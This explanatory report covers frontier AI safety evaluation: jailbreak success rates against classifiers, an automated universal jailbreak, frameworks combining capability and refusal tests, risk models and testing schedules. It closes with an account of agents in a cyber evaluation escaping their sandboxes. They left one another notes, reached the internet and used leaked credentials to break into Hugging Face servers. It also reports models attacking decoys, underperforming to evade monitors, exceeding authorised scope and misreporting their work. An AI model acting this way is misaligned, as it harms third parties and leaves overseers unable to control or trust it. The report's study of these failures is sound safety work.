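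The falling rates are only weak evidence that the safeguards had become stronger, because the counts are so small. If the final system were no better than the first, a result at least as favourable as 13 vulnerabilities in the first and 1 in the final would still occur about one time in seven, given the number of attempts on each. For universal jailbreaks, a result of 4 in the first and none in the final would occur more than a third of the time. Even these calculations treat every attempt as independent, although one tester may submit thousands of variations on a single idea. The team also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series, and the systems did not all protect the same model.

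The paid testers found no universal jailbreaks for the third system in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This shows that a bound calculated from one group of attackers need not hold for another.

A month after Anthropic published the comparison, UK AISI announced an even clearer case, a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 in queries. Its paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that human attackers had fully succeeded against the classifiers only once in over 3,700 hours. The automated attack also defeated the classifier that screened requests to GPT-5.

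A newcomer would have paid more than $330, because AISI had already spent months developing the attack. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. The attack also took 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the flagged requests would probably have ended the attack early. AISI recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added defences against this particular method.

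### Hours to the first universal jailbreak

Testers with enough time usually succeed, so reporting how long they needed may be more informative than reporting whether they succeeded. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the best-known comparison. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the expert time needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes for one leading system to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. The experts could use a publicly known weakness against the first system but needed a new attack for the second.

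Results from other trials can be compared with these, although the testers, questions and access differed. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which also reports that AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fixes.

| Safeguards under attack | Field | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in AISI's comparison | Biology | 10 minutes |
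| System released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| Anthropic's separate checks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 27 hours on average, for the four found |
| Anthropic's single classifier | The same | 100 hours, for the one found |
| Anthropic's final system | The same | None in 1,736 hours of combined effort |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

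In biology and related fields, the time attackers need to get past safeguards has risen from minutes to days, at least for the best-defended systems. There was no such rise in cybersecurity between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Part of the reason may be that defensive cybersecurity work resembles attacks, since AISI suggests that misuse is easier to defend against in areas with fewer harmless applications.

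Hours of expert time are easier to relate to a real attacker than a success rate of one in 100,000, but they aren't a standard unit. AISI's experts bring methods from every system they have broken before, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. The 27-hour average is based on self-reported hours and covers only the testers who succeeded. Including the time of everyone who gave up would raise it.

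The 1,736 hours for Anthropic's final system are a combined total across testers, and might represent many people trying the same obvious ideas for a few days each. Even if every hour had been equally productive, the rule of three would imply that a universal jailbreak takes at least about 580 hours on average. That is still well above the 100 hours for the single classifier, but it applies only to testers like those in the trial.

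Developers can't expect the times to lengthen just because their models improve. When AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort each company puts into its defences, and where. The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 fits this explanation. The number of expert-chosen attacks that were universal in biology fell from ten to zero, but the newer model was at least as easy to jailbreak as the old one in each of the other four fields.

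## What do the two sets of results show together?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh how much harm the model could help cause against how hard it is to get that help past its safeguards. The simplest way to combine the two results is to sort models into four groups, as Bowen and colleagues proposed in March 2025. This grouping shows why both tests matter, but it leaves out much of the evidence developers now collect. A rough calculation of the remaining risk can use more of that evidence.

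### The four combinations

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report both kinds of test. Their argument has four premises:

1. Attackers may obtain a model's full abilities through jailbreaks, fine-tuning or theft. Only a test without safeguards estimates what they could then do.
2. Most people can reach only the safeguarded model. Only a test with safeguards estimates what it would give them.
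3. Neither result can be worked out from the other.
4. Good decisions about release, security and further safety work depend on both.

The locksmith example illustrated the third premise, because an ignorant model and an expert one can refuse equally often. Bowen and colleagues support the fourth premise with the following comparison.

| Ability without safeguards | Refusal with safeguards | What follows for release |
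|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Strong | A hosted service and an open-weight release are both likely to be safe |
| Not dangerous | Weak | Release may still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| Dangerous | Strong | A restricted hosted service may be safe, but the developer should keep the weights secure and withhold fine-tuning until its safeguards are highly reliable |
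| Dangerous | Weak | No release of any kind until the safeguards are stronger |

The capability result matters far more than the refusal result for an open-weight release, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The refusal result matters most for a dangerous model offered as a hosted service, where it determines whether the developer releases the model with restrictions or not at all.

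Testers can miss a model's abilities or ways to jailbreak it, so errors in either test tend to make the model look safer than it is. A model near a boundary in the table is therefore more likely to end up too high than too low.

### The case study

Bowen and colleagues tried their method on four leading models of 2024. They had no access to unrestricted versions, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a public test of chemistry knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. The released models almost never refused these questions because they were mild. To measure compliance, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

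| Model | Accuracy | Compliance with unsafe requests | If accuracy above 60% is dangerous | If only accuracy above 80% is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Dangerous, weak refusal | Not dangerous, weak refusal |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Dangerous, strong refusal | Not dangerous, strong refusal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, strong refusal | No change |
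| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, strong refusal | No change |

With the 60% threshold, OpenAI would have to strengthen GPT-4o's safeguards before deploying it in any form. It could offer o1 as a hosted service if it kept the weights secure. The other two models might be safe even with open weights. With the 80% threshold, all four might be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would mainly be a warning about its successors.

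*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) says that the 60% threshold and the 20% compliance rate that separates strong refusal from weak are both arbitrary. The case study shows how the method works, but not whether these models were dangerous.

Even with better thresholds, 39 requests would be too few for a real decision. GPT-4o's result is consistent with a true compliance rate of about 35% to 65%, clearly above 20%. But five compliant answers out of 39, or 13%, are consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 27%, so the other three models could be above or below 20%. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, and a model may be more likely to answer a request that it didn't refuse to write.

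A released model's capability score is at best a lower bound on what an unrestricted version knows, because questions mild enough to avoid refusals may miss the most dangerous knowledge. The compliance test is also limited, since it used plain requests without jailbreaks. Bowen and colleagues partly make up for this by recommending a further test of how easily attackers can get around the safeguards. A model that refuses direct requests but complies after an easy jailbreak would not count as well defended.

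Dividing models into two classes on each measure also exaggerates small differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 55%, might qualify for open release while a model that scored 61% would not, although a six-point difference on a chemistry quiz is hardly enough to show that one model is harmless and the other dangerous.

Refusal rates have the same problem, and they also vary between tests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models on this test refused over 90% of them. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts. On OpenAI's test, 94.3% of Sol's answers to severe prompts were "not unsafe". If every prompt that Sol did not refuse counts as compliance, the 20% threshold would rule out any release based on SecureBio's result but allow a restricted release based on OpenAI's. Both results may be correct, because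 the prompts differed and OpenAI also counted harmless partial answers as successes.

### Is one good safety case enough?

A developer might object that it needs only one convincing safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer could argue that the model cannot do the dangerous work (an inability argument) or that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could (a control argument). On this view, if either argument succeeds, the model is safe to release and the other test seems wasted.

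Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should guide a developer's wider plans as well as justify a single release. A developer can test refusals on a harmless model to see whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous successor, and can test the abilities of a well-defended model to prepare for when its safeguards fail.

Even with this reply, the objection largely holds for the current release. The point about successors is also weakened because developers retrain refusals for each model. Astra refused far more of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the earlier model's refusal rate would have been a poor forecast of the later one's.

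Having both an inability argument and a control argument helps because either could be wrong. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. The benefit would be smaller if they shared a weakness, for example if the model behaved differently whenever it recognised a test.

A control argument also depends on evidence about capabilities, whereas an inability argument doesn't depend on safeguards. A safeguard that fails once in 20 attempts may be good enough to block help with lock-picking but not with a pandemic virus, and the developer can't tell which standard applies without knowing what the model can do. The objection therefore holds for a model that fails easy versions of the dangerous task by a wide margin, but not for one that may be dangerous, which now includes the leading models in at least biology and cybersecurity.

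### Harm without a harmful user

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is designed to address misuse and does not cover misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. A refusal test starts with a harmful request, so it cannot show what the model might do when nobody has made one.

OpenAI treats these as separate routes to harm when it assesses a model with Critical cybersecurity capability. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and placed decoy targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether the models would attack the decoys instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This difference would not have been visible in either the capability score or the refusal rate.

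A deceptive model could also distort the four-way comparison by hiding its abilities so that it is classed as "not dangerous". This is at least technically possible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Developers therefore also need evidence of what a model tends to do on its own initiative, and of whether monitoring would stop it.

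### A simple calculation of remaining risk

For misuse, a developer can replace the four boxes with an estimate of how many additional harmful acts would succeed each year because of the model:

additional successes = *N* × *b* × *k* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *b* is the chance that someone making an attempt gets past the safeguards, and *k* is the share of the model's capability that remains after the bypass. The uplift, *u*, is how much unrestricted use of the model would raise an attempt's chance of success. Multiplying the result by the average damage per success would give the expected harm.

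In the locksmith example, suppose that 1,000 would-be burglars a year try to use the model to learn how to open locks. If 10% of them would succeed without the model and 40% would succeed with unrestricted use of it, the uplift is 0.30.

| Term | Invented value | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (*N*) | 1,000 | Crime records, investigations of misuse and account monitoring |
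| Chance of bypass (*b*) | 0.05 | Attacks on the complete safeguarded system |
| Share of capability kept (*k*) | 0.80 | Capability tests repeated under a jailbreak |
| Uplift (*u*) | 0.30 | Capability tests and human trials without safeguards |

The estimate is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.30, or 12 additional burglaries a year. Without safeguards, *b* and *k* would both equal 1, and the model would add 300. Risk managers call the 300 the inherent risk and the 12 that remain with safeguards the residual risk. If the next model raised the uplift to 0.60, the same safeguards would leave 24 additional burglaries, so they would have to become twice as hard to bypass to keep the residual risk at 12.

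Developers should be cautious about assuming a low value for *k*. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because neither kind of test measures it. Some models of cyber risk leave out safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that attackers already have access to the relevant abilities, so it in effect estimates inherent risk. It suggests that safeguards could be included by also multiplying by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

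#### What an average can hide

Small uncertainties in each term can produce a very large uncertainty in the answer. Suppose the burglary developer knows only that there are between 500 and 2,000 attempts, the chance of bypass is between 0.01 and 0.20, the model keeps between half and all of its capability, and the uplift is between 0.10 and 0.50. The estimate could then be anything from 0.25 to 200 burglaries. Those extremes require every term to be at its lowest or highest value at once, but even the middle of the range is wide. The calculation is more useful for seeing which uncertainty matters most than for forecasting precisely.

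The terms may also depend on one another. People skilled enough to bypass the safeguards might need less help with the locks, in which case multiplying the averages would overestimate the risk. The attempts are also not independent if attackers share a universal jailbreak. A long-run average of 12 burglaries a year could come from years with two or three and, about once every 22 years, a year in which a public jailbreak raises the chance of bypass to 90% and the model adds 216. If the harm were one that kills thousands of people, those rare years would matter more than the average.

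#### Counting the time an attacker must spend

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the time a bypass takes instead of a single chance of bypass. Red-teamers try to get help with a representative set of harmful requests while the developer records how long they spend. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unrestricted model would give). The method therefore measures both how good the help is and how hard it is to get.

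The developer tells the red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their total. It doesn't enforce the bans, since constant bans would leave the red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to establish how much time each ban should add. This is a sensible way to include a defence that many attack tests leave out.

To turn these times into an estimate of risk, the developer calculates

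*R*(*A*) = *aD* ∫ *p*<sub>*A*</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *p*<sub>*A*</sub>(*t*) gives the chance of success after spending time *t*, for a given assistant *A* or for none. The distribution *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* once for the safeguarded assistant and once for a world without it, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

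Capability tests inform the success curve for the unrestricted model. The developer then delays that curve by the time needed to evade the safeguards. If a user makes *Q* requests a day to the unrestricted model and needs *E*(*r*) extra days to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

A would-be burglar who needs 30 answers and can get 10 a day from an unrestricted model would finish in three days. If evading the safeguards adds 11 days, reaching the same chance of success would take two weeks. Suppose half of all would-be burglars would spend three days but only 2% would spend two weeks. The safeguards would then deter most of those who would otherwise have tried, even though a patient attacker could still get every answer.

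A published universal jailbreak would remove most of that delay for everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated this case and found that, with their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still needed time to carry out the harm. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would have acted in time. This result depends on the harm being slow to carry out, and they say their approach is hard to justify when a few requests could cause serious damage.

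Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It relies on experts to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how persistent people are, and it assumes that users make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Choosing cautious values helps, but doing so at every step could make a fairly safe AI model look unacceptable. The toy model's main value is probably that developers who use it have to write down their assumptions, which others can then dispute.

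### How OpenAI and Google combine the results

OpenAI and Google rely more on judgement than on a calculation like this. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk from the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report together, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The capability finding determines what the safeguards must achieve. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

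OpenAI adapted the safeguards for GPT-5.6 to each model's abilities. Astra has a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and OpenAI concluded from its safeguard tests that the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra therefore belongs in the "dangerous, strong refusal" group, provided that "strong" covers the whole system and not just the model's refusals. But OpenAI does not state how low a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimized, so readers cannot check whether the test results justify the decision.

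Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly separates inherent from residual risk. Google first compares a model's abilities with two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels are lower and cover significant but less severe harm. If the model reaches none of these levels, Google deems the risk acceptable on that ground alone. The soundness of this inability argument depends on how hard testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

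If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google assesses the residual risk before releasing it. A Critical level also requires a safety case. Several factors Google considers correspond to terms in the simple calculation. Past incidents and the scale of the release are relevant to the number of attempts, and tests of refusals and jailbreaks are relevant to the chance of bypass.

Google's misuse levels compare the model with a world without generative AI, but Google may also consider whether other public models offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. This changes the uplift and can decide the outcome. If a rival's unprotected model already allowed 35% of the would-be burglars to succeed, the new model's uplift would fall from 30 percentage points to 5, and the number of additional burglaries would fall from 12 to two.

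Two burglaries is a fair estimate of what this release adds, but it leaves out those that the rival's model already makes possible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

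Other safety-critical industries make someone answerable for the risk that remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that developers in these industries document what they have done about each residual risk, and a "risk owner" then either accepts the risk or commits more resources to reducing it. Google's framework assigns this decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee.

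Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies also set a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm they will accept. Each capability threshold would then have a matching safeguard threshold, strict enough to keep the residual risk within the tolerance. They reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. If the developer in the burglary example had set a limit of 20 additional burglaries a year, its current model would pass because it adds 12. The successor adds 24, so it would need better safeguards before release.

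## When during training and deployment is each test run?

The successor model in the burglary example needed better safeguards before release, and its developer would have to learn this early enough to build them. But some tests work only on a nearly finished model, and the slowest take months. Developers therefore spread testing across training and deployment, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Typical tests | Decision |
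|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts from smaller and earlier models | Whether to start, and under what protection |
| During training | Quick automatic tests on saved copies | Whether to continue or test more deeply |
| Late in post-training | Full capability tests, often on a helpful-only version | Which capability thresholds the model may have reached |
| Before internal use | Tests of the model's own conduct and of the monitors | Whether staff may use it |
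| Before release | Refusal tests, attacks on safeguards, deployment simulation | Whether to release, restrict or hold back |
| After release | Monitoring, new attacks, repeated tests | Whether to repair safeguards or narrow access |

### Before and during training

Before a training run there is no model to test, so developers predict a model's abilities from smaller models and the amount of computing power they plan to add. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (the part of post-training in which a model earns rewards for success) on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and studied the results. Such forecasts can miss an ability that appears only at full scale, so they are a better reason for adding precautions than for skipping later tests.

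During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can quickly run automated question sets, or benchmarks, on them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmarks may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning. A checkpoint that can't yet follow instructions may fail a biology test even if it has the relevant knowledge. Developers therefore also track leading indicators, such as general scientific reasoning, that tend to improve along with dangerous skills. If scores come close to a threshold, developers run slower, more realistic tests.

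Developers run the full capability tests late in development because post-training adds much of a model's practical skill. The slowest studies, such as the laboratory trial with novices, finish after stronger models have come out. To apply the results of such a trial to a new model, a developer has to compare the old and new models on quicker tests.

Testers can begin attacking safeguards while the model is still being trained. OpenAI gave outside testers several months of access to versions of GPT-4o at different stages of training and safeguard development. Starting early leaves time to fix the problems they find, though testers may spend some of that time on versions that customers never use.

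### Review before internal use

A developer's staff use a new model before the public does, and often give it more access than the public does. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, explains that OpenAI employees can connect an internal model to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. A model with that access could do serious damage even if it is never released.

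OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In the internal stage, employees use it for practical work. In the external stage, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI tests both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

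During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how far it can trust the model's conduct. Once the model has wider access, its conduct and the controls built around it matter more. OpenAI also tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation for Astra, which the model had to pass before staff could use it. The general standard at each stage is that the combined protections must be sufficient for the model's abilities and access. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement.

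Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025. Its Frontier Safety Framework had required a safety case before external release, and version 3.0 extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research.

### Review before release

At the release review, the developer weighs the capability results against the safeguard results, but a model can also fail for other reasons. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users.

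GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. The trade-off is plausible, since a model that gives up less easily may be more likely to work around a restriction.

ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Most of the recent incidents with its agents had happened during internal evaluations, so withholding the model from customers removed only part of the risk. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

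A developer can also release a model in steps, which lets it study real use while few people have access. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that some cybersecurity customers got GPT-6 Astra first and other paying customers later.

### Testing after release

After release, the developer can see what users and attackers do. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools for unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for later risk assessments.

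Outside tests can also find problems at this stage. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it had left the decoy targets alone. On 28 September, after the release, AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The scenarios differed, so both findings can be right, but Astra's good conduct in one was evidently a poor predictor of its conduct in the other.

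### What triggers a new test

The reason for retesting determines which tests to repeat. Further training can change both a model's capabilities and what it refuses, so it calls for both capability and safeguard tests. A new jailbreak affects only the safeguards. New tools mainly affect capability. For example, giving the retrained gpt-oss a web browser improved its biology results.

Even an unchanged model may need a new capability test. AISI found that agents' measured ability changed when it let them use more computing power. As computing gets cheaper, attackers may afford a level of performance that the original test did not reach. OpenAI may also repeat red teaming periodically, or after changes to its infrastructure, its application code or the threats it faces.

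*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of 12 developers. It found that nine of the policies address when or how often to test, while those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. The table shows how three developers' rules have changed and also includes Microsoft's rules. Several of the rules use "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

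| Policy | When the developer tests again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | At every doubling of effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2023 | At every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Aims for every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Microsoft, 2025 | During and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months |
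| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements |
| OpenAI, 2025 | For a new frontier model, a much more capable agent, a significant change in deployment or an unexpected jump in ability |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | "Regularly", and when a model may be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones |

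OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved from fixed intervals towards using judgement about when to test. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with one built around risk reports, which it undertakes to publish every three to six months. A fixed interval is easy to check, but if it is measured in computing power, it can miss progress that comes from better tools. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer that relies on judgement should have tested sooner, although a rule of this kind can cover such progress.

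### The safety margin

Because a model can improve between tests, a developer may set an early-warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous. Google DeepMind calls this an alert threshold and uses it to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so that training could continue safely while testers worked.

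How large the margin must be depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that ability doubles every *D* months, the developer tests every *T* months, and it needs *S* months to prepare stronger safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level. The developer then learns nothing for *T* months and needs another *S* months to respond, so the dangerous level must be higher than the warning level by a factor of at least

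*m* = 2^((*T* + *S*)/*D*)

For the locksmith model, let ability be the length of the longest job it can complete, measured by how long a skilled locksmith would take. The developer considers eight-hour jobs dangerous, tests every three months and needs three months to improve its safeguards. (All these figures are invented.)

| Ability doubles every | Margin needed | Highest safe warning level |
|---|---|---|
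| 12 months | 1.4 times | 5.7 hours |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 hours |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2 hours |
| 2 months | 8 times | 1 hour |

A developer that expected ability to double every six months would set the warning at four hours. If ability actually doubled every three months, a model just below the warning at one test would reach the dangerous level by the next, leaving no time to prepare. More frequent tests would help, but even with continuous testing, the three months of preparation would require a twofold margin at that pace. The developer could avoid needing that margin by building the safeguards before the warning came.

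Models' cyber capabilities have improved fast enough to make this a practical problem. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, that the pace has increased, and that recent models exceeded the earlier trend.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but abilities can jump from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 after concluding that it had not reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. An early warning based only on released models would have given about a month's notice, which is too little for a safeguard that takes about three months to build.

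### When the tested version is not the released one

Developers often keep training a model while testers examine it. Suppose the locksmith model scores 30 out of 40 in June, below a threshold of 32, and two more weeks of post-training raise its score to 34 before release. A report based on the June checkpoint would wrongly place the released model below the threshold.

Late changes to safeguards could make the results better or worse, and outside testers don't always get to check those changes. For example, AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fixes for GPT-5.5.

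Test results may not match the deployed product even if the model's weights stay the same. When OpenAI published charts of Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, it noted that they reflected Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. A reader who missed the note would greatly overestimate what an ordinary account could get from the model.

The practical remedy is to repeat the quick tests on the exact version and configuration to be released, and to repeat the slow ones if the quick results have changed. A program can quickly replay known jailbreaks, but experts must spend more time testing to find out whether a late change has created a new weakness.

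### How testing moved earlier in 2026

In late 2024, AISI called its tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet "pre-deployment" evaluations. METR's comparison a year later shows that some companies' policies still focused on release. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for stopping deployment, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had conditions for stopping development.

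In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring.

On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. Since a Critical model needs safeguards even during development, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's use as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

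OpenAI set out the wider rules on 18 August. Every reinforcement-learning run or evaluation that uses tools must be monitored if the model is at least as capable as Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September.

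OpenAI began putting stricter controls in place when it could not rule out the danger, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. But when the warning came, Astra already existed and staff had begun work with it that did not meet the new controls. To have those controls ready in time, OpenAI would have needed a warning from a forecast or a test of an earlier checkpoint.

IT之家 reports another halt, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model reached the internet on 20 September. The model gained access during training through a network misconfiguration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines OpenAI published on 29 September. They recommend using checkpoints from current training runs to attack the sandboxes, and setting limits on how often a model may recognise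 tests before the developer must intervene. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and they treat full safety cases as a goal to work towards.

Governments have also begun to look at these earlier stages. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge "during AI development itself". AISI wants to help the industry develop standards and is not seeking to impose requirements.

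Four days later, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The agencies advise developers to carry out a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, and to start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A developer that followed this advice would review the danger of a capability test before running it, as well as the danger of the model afterwards.

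## Can testing an unrestricted model cause harm?

A capability test can do harm when the model has tools and acts on real computers. A biology questionnaire produces only text, which testers can store securely. In a cybersecurity test, they give the model software, time and an instruction to attack something. They also switch off the usual filters, because a filter that blocks attack code would also block the answers they want to count.

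### The test behind the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of this kind called ExploitGym. In the task described in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a known flaw in real software and must turn it into a working attack. To prove that the attack works, it retrieves a "flag", a piece of text it can reach only by running code without permission. In the paper's own trials, with safeguards disabled and a two-hour limit, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks.

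OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never intended to release, to estimate their maximum cyber ability and decide what safeguards they needed. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), the first public account, the models ran with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that block cyberattacks in the product. OpenAI meant each agent (a copy of a model working with tools) to stay in its own sandbox, without internet access or contact with the others. Agents could install software only through an internal package service.

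According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried to get out through the package service and failed. Other agents then began leaving notes for one another in the service, and on 26 May some of them used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not grasp their significance.

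On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the alert to the test and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the service failed under the agents' traffic. This time OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

Within about a day, agents got back on the internet through another unknown flaw, and they soon had a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed online and shared them. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and new flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

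Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, OpenAI staff traced an alert about the company's own research systems to the tests. They connected the tests to the break-in on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July.

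In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The alert of 27 June is the clearest case, because the monitoring worked but people let the run continue.

### Why the agents left the test

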